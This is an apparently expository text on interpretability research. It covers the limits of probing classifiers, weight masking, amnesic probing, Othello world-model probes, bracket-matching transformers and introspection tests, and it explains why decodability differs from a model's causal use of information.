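average loss of the model with weights φ ∗ Z + λ × expected share of the mask that is not zero

Here ∗ multiplies each weight by its mask value, and λ sets how strongly training pushes toward removing weights. A choice between 0 and 1 has no gradient, so during training each mask value is drawn at random from a learned distribution over numbers between 0 and 1. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025), which uses the same method, rounds the values to 0 or 1 after training.

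The mask needs few bits to describe. Cao and colleagues usually mask whole neurons, which takes 768 bits for each of BERT's 72 weight matrices, or 55,296 bits in total. The MLP probe they compare it with has two 768-by-768 matrices and needs at least one bit for each of their roughly 1.18 million numbers. Both methods also train a head on top.

They tested the methods on the trained BERT, on a copy with random layers but trained word embeddings, and on a copy with random weights throughout:

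| Task | Method | Trained BERT | Random layers | All random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | Mask | 93.4 | 87.5 | 71.5 |
| | MLP probe | 90.3 | 86.5 | 69.2 |
| | Fine-tuning | 95.7 | 86.5 | 84.4 |
| Dependencies | Mask | 86.9 | 54.3 | 39.8 |
| | MLP probe | 76.7 | 54.1 | 42.8 |
| | Fine-tuning | 89.9 | 79.1 | 74.5 |
| Names | Mask | 87.9 | 68.1 | 30.8 |
| | MLP probe | 84.8 | 69.4 | 53.3 |
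| | Fine-tuning | 93.7 | 81.8 | 70.1 |

The fine-tuning rows show how much a model can learn from the labels alone. A model fine-tuned without pretraining scored 84.4 on parts of speech and 74.5 on dependencies.

On the trained BERT, the mask scored 3.1 points higher than the MLP probe on parts of speech and names, and 10.2 points higher on dependencies. Cao and colleagues also write that the mask is worse than an MLP at learning a task on its own, because it scores lower on random models. However, it scored lower in only three of the six comparisons, and the difference was large only for names on the fully random model. The mask scored higher than the MLP on parts of speech with both random models, and 0.2 points higher on dependencies with random layers.

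These figures don't include a linear probe, and the MLP reads only BERT's last layer. A mask can remove much of what the upper layers add, letting information from lower layers reach the output nearly unchanged. Some of the mask's advantage may come from this access to better layers, so an MLP probe on a middle layer would be a fairer comparison. The masks do seem to use differences between layers, since those for parts of speech kept more weights in the lower layers and those for names kept more in the higher ones. But in a model with random layers, the kept weights were spread evenly.

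A successful mask shows that the trained weights contain a subnetwork that can do the task with a suitable head. The whole model need not do the task, because removing weights can create a representation as well as reveal one. Take the two units u = ReLU(a + b) and v = ReLU(a + b − 1) from the two-bit example, and add a third unit v′ that is an exact copy of v. Suppose that the next layer computes

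t = u − 2v + 2v′

The last two terms cancel, so t equals a + b, and no linear probe on t can detect whether exactly one bit is 1. Setting the weight on v′ to zero leaves u − 2v, which is the exclusive or of a and b. Masking a single weight therefore creates a perfect linear encoding that the original model did not have at that point.

Researchers have also used masks to teach models new tasks. Cao and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Mallya and colleagues, who adapted an ImageNet classifier to new tasks by learning only which weights to keep. They also cite later work that used masks instead of fine-tuning on language models. A mask's small size limits how much it can learn, but its score on a task doesn't by itself show that the original model had learned that task.

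#### Adding low-rank adapters

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained classifiers to flag invented names, dates and citations while a language model is still writing. Claude 4 Sonnet labelled the entities in long answers by checking them with web search, and the classifiers learned to predict those labels from the answering model's activations. A linear probe in a late layer of Llama-3.3-70B reached an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for a method that samples several answers and measures how much their meaning varies.

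They then added low-rank (LoRA) adapters to every layer below the head and trained the adapters and head together. This raised the AUROC to 0.90. The plain probe had already achieved most of the improvement over the sampling method.

Adapters also change what the model writes, so Obeso and colleagues included a second term in the loss:

L = (1 − λ) L_probe + λ L_reg

L_probe is the error in detecting invented entities. L_reg is either the next-token prediction loss or the KL divergence between the predictions of the adapted and original models. In most experiments, λ was 0.01.

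Even if the KL term were zero, the adapters could have changed the internal representations. Models with identical outputs can represent the same input differently, as in Lee and Kondor's theorem, and the detection loss rewards changes that make invented entities easier to separate. The 0.87 therefore measures what a linear probe can decode from the original Llama, while the extra 0.03 was measured on the adapted model. This gain may come from combining information the original already had or from learning the labels better, and the AUROC does not show which. For a monitoring tool, the difference may not matter as long as the adapted model is the one in use and its answers have not become worse.

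Both scores are measured against Claude's labels, which are imperfect. A human checker agreed with Claude on 84% of 50 entities, and in a test with planted errors, Claude found 80.6% of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities. A classifier that learns to reproduce Claude's labeling errors could therefore improve its AUROC without getting better at detecting real errors.

Even the plain probe's score of 0.87 doesn't show that Llama represents its own uncertainty. Obeso and colleagues found that probes on one model can also detect invented entities in another model's text, and they take this to mean that the probes capture general patterns of hallucination. To do this, a probe must use something other than the internal state of the model that wrote the text, such as how plausible the text is to the model reading it.

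## Tests of whether the model uses what a probe finds

A probe can show that a frozen model's representation encodes a property, but not whether the rest of the model uses it. Suppose an encoder copies two bits, a and b, into its representation, and the model's output layer weights a by 1 and b by 0. A linear probe recovers b perfectly, yet changing b in the representation never changes the output. Freezing the model and keeping the probe linear do not help, because neither involves the output weights, which alone determine whether b affects the output.

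Belinkov describes a disconnect between the probe and the original model, which are trained in separate steps. The probe is scored without reference to the model's original task. To find out whether the model uses a property, researchers have to change something and see how the model's output changes.

### Properties that could not help the model

One approach is to train a model on data where a property is useless and then probe for that property. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, did this with natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They filtered a large dataset to keep only sentence pairs whose main verbs were both in the past tense. Since tense never varied, it could not help a model choose an answer. They built similar control datasets in which every subject, or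 every direct object, was singular.

They trained sentence encoders on each control dataset and on an equally large sample of ordinary data, froze them, and fitted MLP probes with 200 hidden units. The probing sentences varied in the property, so guessing would score 50%. The words that carried the property differed between the probe's training and test sentences, so memorising those words would not help. One encoder added up word vectors. The others were BiLSTMs that represented a sentence by the average, the maximum or the last of their outputs.

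| Encoder | Tense: ordinary data | Tense: constant | Subject: ordinary data | Subject: constant | Object: ordinary data | Object: constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of word vectors | 82.4% | 82.2% | 76.6% | 75.7% | 75.5% | 74.4% |
| BiLSTM, average | 82.9% | 82.8% | 79.5% | 78.8% | 76.1% | 75.5% |
| BiLSTM, maximum | 81.1% | 81.0% | 78.6% | 79.5% | 74.8% | 72.4% |
| BiLSTM, last | 80.4% | 78.4% | 81.5% | 78.9% | 72.7% | 72.8% |

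Making the property useless lowered the probe's accuracy by at most 2.6 points. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors that the encoders started with. When Ravichander and colleagues replaced these with random vectors and trained the averaging BiLSTM on the full dataset, the tense probe's accuracy fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. Even with random starting vectors, the probe was about as accurate on encoders trained with constant tense (63.1%) as on those trained with varied tense (63.8%).

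The automatic procedure that selected past-tense sentences for the control datasets agreed with the probing dataset's tense labels only 89% of the time, so some present-tense sentences probably got in. A synthetic task avoids this problem. The model had to judge whether two strings of letters began with the same letter, while the letter c appeared later in a random half of the strings. Probes still detected c well above chance. They did worse on encoders with fewer units, although these encoders did the main task about equally well. This suggests that large encoders keep irrelevant information partly because they have room for it.

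These results show that a probe scores about the same whether or not the model could have benefited from the property, so we cannot tell from the score whether the model uses that property. Ordinary inference models may still use tense.

### Removing a property and rerunning the model

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) test directly whether a model uses a property. They remove the property from the representation, pass what remains to the rest of the model, and measure how much its predictions worsen.

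To delete a yes-or-no property, they train a linear probe with weights w and subtract from each representation h its component along w:

h′ = h − (w·h / ‖w‖²) w

Now w·h′ is zero for every input, so this probe gives the same output for all of them. A new probe may still find the property along another direction, so they train one on h′ and remove its direction too. They repeat this until a new probe's accuracy is at most one point higher than that of always giving the most common label. With several labels, each round removes one direction per label.

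They decided against adversarial training, which Elazar and Goldberg had used to hide an author's race, because it retrains the encoder. Any change in behaviour would then be that of a new model, whereas projection leaves the original model's parameters unchanged.

Deleting directions can hurt a model whatever those directions contain, so Elazar and colleagues also deleted an equal number of random ones. The table gives BERT's accuracy at predicting hidden words:

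| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | BERT intact | Property removed | Random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 35 | 85.5% | 57.7% | 56.9% | 57.5% |
| End of a phrase | 52 | 83.2% | 57.7% | 56.2% | 57.3% |
| Names | 95 | 90.7% | 57.7% | 48.4% | 56.9% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 240 | 84.4% | 57.0% | 33.3% | 54.6% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 675 | 78.3% | 57.0% | 6.0% | 24.7% |
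| Grammatical relation | 820 | 71.2% | 57.0% | 4.7% | 4.7% |

Probes for phrase starts and for the 12 parts of speech were almost equally accurate, though always guessing the most common label would be right 59% of the time for phrase starts and 32% for parts of speech. Removing part-of-speech information lowered BERT's word-prediction accuracy by 23.7 points, compared with 2.4 for removing random directions. Removing phrase-start information lowered it by 0.8 points, compared with 0.3 for random directions. When BERT could see the word it had to predict, removing phrase-boundary information slightly raised its accuracy.

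The last row is not evidence for or against the model using what the probes find. BERT's vectors have only 768 dimensions, so removing 820 directions leaves nothing, whether the directions come from probes or are chosen at random.

The errors also changed as one would expect if BERT relied on parts of speech. Removing information about the 12 part-of-speech tags lowered accuracy on determiners such as "the" from 82% to 17%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%. For 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, BERT predicted a noun or verb 200 times before the removal and 3,982 times after. A general loss of quality would not obviously produce this pattern.

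Elazar and colleagues conclude that probe accuracy doesn't correlate with a property's importance to the model. Their rank correlation was close to zero, but it covers only six properties, too few to rule out a real relationship. The contrast between phrase starts and parts of speech is the better evidence.

### What removal misses and what else it damages

The procedure deletes only what a linear probe can find. If the representation holds copied bits and the property is their exclusive or, the procedure would find no direction to remove, although a later nonlinear layer could still compute the property. A small effect may therefore mean that the model uses the property in a nonlinear form, which weakens the conclusion about phrase boundaries.

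BERT's later layers recovered deleted information. When Elazar and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from one of the first seven layers, without masking the input words, linear probes newly trained on later layers came within 6 to 13 points of their usual accuracy. The information must have survived the removal in some other form.

Removal can also delete too much. Suppose a representation has no direction for a word's grammatical role but has one for the word's position, and position predicts the role 80% of the time. A probe for the role will find the position direction. Deleting that direction will hurt any model that relies on position, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the model uses grammatical roles. Deleting random directions does not control for this, because the model is unlikely to depend on them as heavily as on position. A stricter comparison would be to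 remove a different property that takes up the same number of directions.

Elazar and colleagues tried to address the problem by restoring the deleted property. They attached a small vector for the correct label to each damaged representation and trained the output layer to use it. With the 12 parts of speech, accuracy recovered to 66.5%, so the missing labels could account for the loss. But 66.5% is well above the intact model's 57.0%. The vector supplied the true part of speech of a hidden word, which BERT normally has to infer, and the output layer had extra training. The recovery could therefore hide other damage. With grammatical relations, accuracy recovered only to 20.5%.

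Researchers can also strengthen a property instead of deleting it. Belinkov describes a 2018 experiment in which Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe's gradients to adjust a language model's representations of grammatical number. The model's predictions improved on sentences designed to test subject-verb agreement, while its general performance changed little. Giulianelli and colleagues concluded that probes can identify features a model uses, whereas Elazar and colleagues concluded that they do not always. Both can be right, since they studied different properties in different models.

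### A board game and two kinds of probe

Othello provided a particularly clear test of the choice between linear and deeper probes. The game is played with black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. A player must place each disc to trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour, so the legal moves depend on the whole board and on whose turn it is.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer language model on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. The model saw each game only as a list of squares, such as C4 or D3, with no board, colours or rules. After training, its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before. Memorised games could not explain this, because a model trained on games that used only three of the four possible opening moves still made illegal predictions just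 0.02% of the time.

To see whether the model represented the board, Li and colleagues trained probes to label each square black, white or empty. The best linear probe was wrong on 20.4% of squares, not much better than a linear probe on an untrained network, which was wrong on 26.7%. An MLP probe with one hidden layer was wrong on 1.7%, compared with 25.4% on the untrained network. They concluded that the model represented the board in an essentially nonlinear way.

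Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, studied the same trained network but changed the labels. Instead of black and white, their probe distinguished discs belonging to the player about to move ("mine") from those of the opponent ("yours"). These are the lowest error rates at any layer:

| Probe | Labels | Li and colleagues | Nanda and colleagues |
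|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 20.4% | 25.0% |
| MLP | Black, white, empty | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | – | 0.4% |

With the new labels, a linear probe beat the MLP. The reason is the same as for exclusive or. Write +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and write +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. Then

colour = owner × turn

where +1 means black and −1 means white. If the network has separate linear encodings of owner and turn, no linear probe can compute their product, but an MLP can (and so could a probe of degree 2).

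The linear probes' error rates fit this explanation. About 53% of squares are empty. A probe that recognised every empty square but guessed the colour of each disc would be wrong on half of the remaining 47%, or 23.5% of all squares. Both error rates are close to that figure.

### Editing the board inside the network

Both groups then tested whether the network uses the board it represents. Li and colleagues kept their MLP probe fixed and adjusted the activations x until the probe reported a different board B′, with one disc changed:

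x′ = x − α ∂L(p(x), B′)/∂x

Here p is the probe, L is its loss and α is the size of each step. Li and colleagues repeated the edit at each layer from a middle one to the last, then checked the network's predictions against the moves that would be legal on B′. If N moves were legal, they took the network's N most probable moves and counted the illegal moves among them plus the legal moves missing from them.

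Nanda and colleagues simply added the linear probe's "mine", "yours" or "empty" direction to the activations. In their comparison, the average number of errors was:

| Edit | No intervention | Gradient of the MLP probe | Adding a linear direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a disc's colour | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Empty a square | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

This is strong evidence that the network uses what the probe found, because its predictions changed to the legal moves for a specific new board, which mere damage to the network would not have produced. Li and colleagues' edits also worked on boards that no legal game can reach, where errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06, so the network was not just recalling positions from training.

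Yet Li and colleagues could not tell from their successful edits that they had chosen the wrong labels. On any given turn, changing a disc from black to white also changes its owner, so an edit through a colour probe should have the same effect as one through an owner probe. The edits showed that the network uses information about the board, but not whether it represents discs by colour or by owner.

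An edit can also fail to change a model's predictions even when the model uses the edited information. Nanda and colleagues found that the predictions changed only when they edited enough layers. They suggest that later layers may still use unedited information from earlier ones, or undo the edit. A researcher who edited one layer and saw no effect could wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use its representation of the board.

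The network also does not always depend on a complete board. From about the middle of a game, it often predicts moves correctly at an earlier layer than the one where it has a fully correct board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler rules may be enough once few squares are empty. Edits to the board still worked in this part of the game, reducing errors from 1.99 to 0.11, so the network probably uses the board alongside some other method.

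The linear probe failed because the labels were poorly chosen, and the MLP probe hid this by converting owners to colours itself. But the MLP probe did show that the network had information about the whole board, which the linear result alone would have given little reason to suspect. Running both probes is more informative than running either alone, and a large gap between their results is a good reason to try other labels.

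There may be no single correct way to label what a network represents. Nanda and colleagues imagine a network that computes gravitational force and has a neuron equal to the square of the distance between two objects. A researcher would call this representation nonlinear when looking for distance but linear when looking for squared distance. What counts as a shallow probe therefore depends partly on how the researcher describes the property.

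*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) extends this finding beyond the small network. It concludes that seven language models trained on Othello, including Llama-2 and Qwen2.5, all learn the layout of the board.

### Matching brackets

The Othello model used the property that the probe decoded, but *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026) found cases where a model apparently did not use a decodable property. The study trained small two-layer transformers, with one attention head per layer, on sequences of nested brackets such as ([{}]). To predict a closing bracket, the model needs the type of the most recent bracket still open.

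Sharma and colleagues examined three quantities. Depth is the number of open brackets, which runs 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0 in this example. Distance is how far apart two brackets are in the tree that the nesting forms. The top of the stack is the position of the most recent open bracket. The researchers used linear probes for depth and distance, and read the top of the stack directly from the second layer's attention, which went almost entirely to the correct bracket.

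All three were decodable, but interfering with them had very different effects. On the harder versions of the task, the depth probe's predictions correlated at about 0.67 with the true depth, yet removing the directions it used did not lower the model's accuracy. Removing a few distance directions also had almost no effect, while removing the same number of random directions did substantial harm. When Sharma and colleagues blocked the second layer's attention to the top of the stack, accuracy on widely separated brackets fell by 96.7 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points when they blocked attention to a randomly chosen bracket.

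They also ran the model on a corrupted sequence and copied in activations from the correct one at different stages. Activations from before the second layer's attention never restored the right answer, while those from just after it always did. This shows that the model retrieves the matching bracket in the second layer's attention.

However, these tests are not quite directly comparable. Blocking attention to the matching bracket cuts off the only direct route to the answer, while the tests of depth and distance remove a few directions from a vector. Depth and distance may also help the model find the right bracket. When Sharma and colleagues intervened on the vectors that determine where attention goes, they found that the decoded directions take part in that computation. The safest conclusion is that the model can do without these directions in the places where they removed them, though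 it may still use depth or distance elsewhere.

The same architecture showed a similar pattern when trained to make a verb agree with its subject, with up to three distracting phrases between them. Blocking attention from the verb to the subject reduced accuracy to chance in three of four training runs. The fourth model had presumably learned another way to make the verb agree.

### Asking the model directly

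With a language model, researchers can also compare a probe's answer with the model's own. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) did this with OLMo 3 32B, an open model with published checkpoints from throughout its training. The researchers gave the model nine short numbered sentences and added a vector to its activations for one of them. They then asked the model which sentence had been altered and took the most probable digit as its answer. They also trained a linear probe to identify the same sentence from the activations at the final token, where the model gives its answer.

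With a vector four times as long as a typical activation, added at the first layer, the results were:

| Stage of training | Probe | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 37.2% | – |
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Finished base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

Random guessing would be right one time in nine, or 11.1% of the time, so the model's answers after 8.4 billion tokens were no better than guesses, even though a probe could find the altered sentence almost every time. During the rest of training, the model's score rose by 78.5 points, while the probe's barely changed.

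The probe had an easier job in one respect, because it learned from 288 labelled trials while the model had no examples. At so early a stage, the model may have been unable to follow the question, even if its later layers could have used the information in some other way. The layer where the researchers added the vector also mattered. The finished model answered correctly only 37.7% of the time when they added it at layer 6, so a low score in one setup does not show that the model would fail in every setup.

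The match between probe and model at the end of training doesn't show that the model uses what the probe finds. Rubin and colleagues acknowledge that both may be right about the same sentence for different reasons. To test whether the model uses the directions the probe relies on, one could delete them and ask the model the question again.

Even a causal link would not amount to much insight by the model into its own workings. In networks with random weights, a probe could still identify the altered sentence 21.5% of the time after 256 further tokens, compared with 10.9% when the researchers added no vector. The vectors in this test were stronger, and the text contained no question. Even in an untrained network, a large disturbance leaves traces that spread, so a correct answer may require only that the model has learned to read an obvious trace.

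### Why fine-tuning does not close the gap

Unlike probing, fine-tuning scores the model's own output. But a high score doesn't show that the original model used the property, because training can create the connection between the property and the output. For example, the model that copies a and b but outputs only a doesn't use b. If we fine-tune it to output b, training can change the output weights from (1, 0) to (0, 1), and the fine-tuned model will get every case right.

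The same applies to introspection. Rubin and colleagues cite work in which Hahami and colleagues fine-tuned small models and made them better at locating altered sentences. This shows that those models can learn to report such a change, but it doesn't show that they used the information before fine-tuning.

In a 2021 study that Belinkov describes, Feder and colleagues used an adversary to remove properties from a model while continuing to train it. They could accurately estimate how much those properties affected the tasks the model performed after fine-tuning. This is useful to someone who plans to deploy a fine-tuned model, but it doesn't show whether the original model used those properties, because the further training may have changed which properties matter.

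Limiting how much of the model can change does not solve the problem. Training only a new output head is ordinary probing, which can show that information is decodable but not that the model uses it. If training also updates the layers below, success shows what the model can be trained to do. To find out what the original model uses, researchers have to keep its parameters fixed and intervene on its activations, as both Othello studies did.
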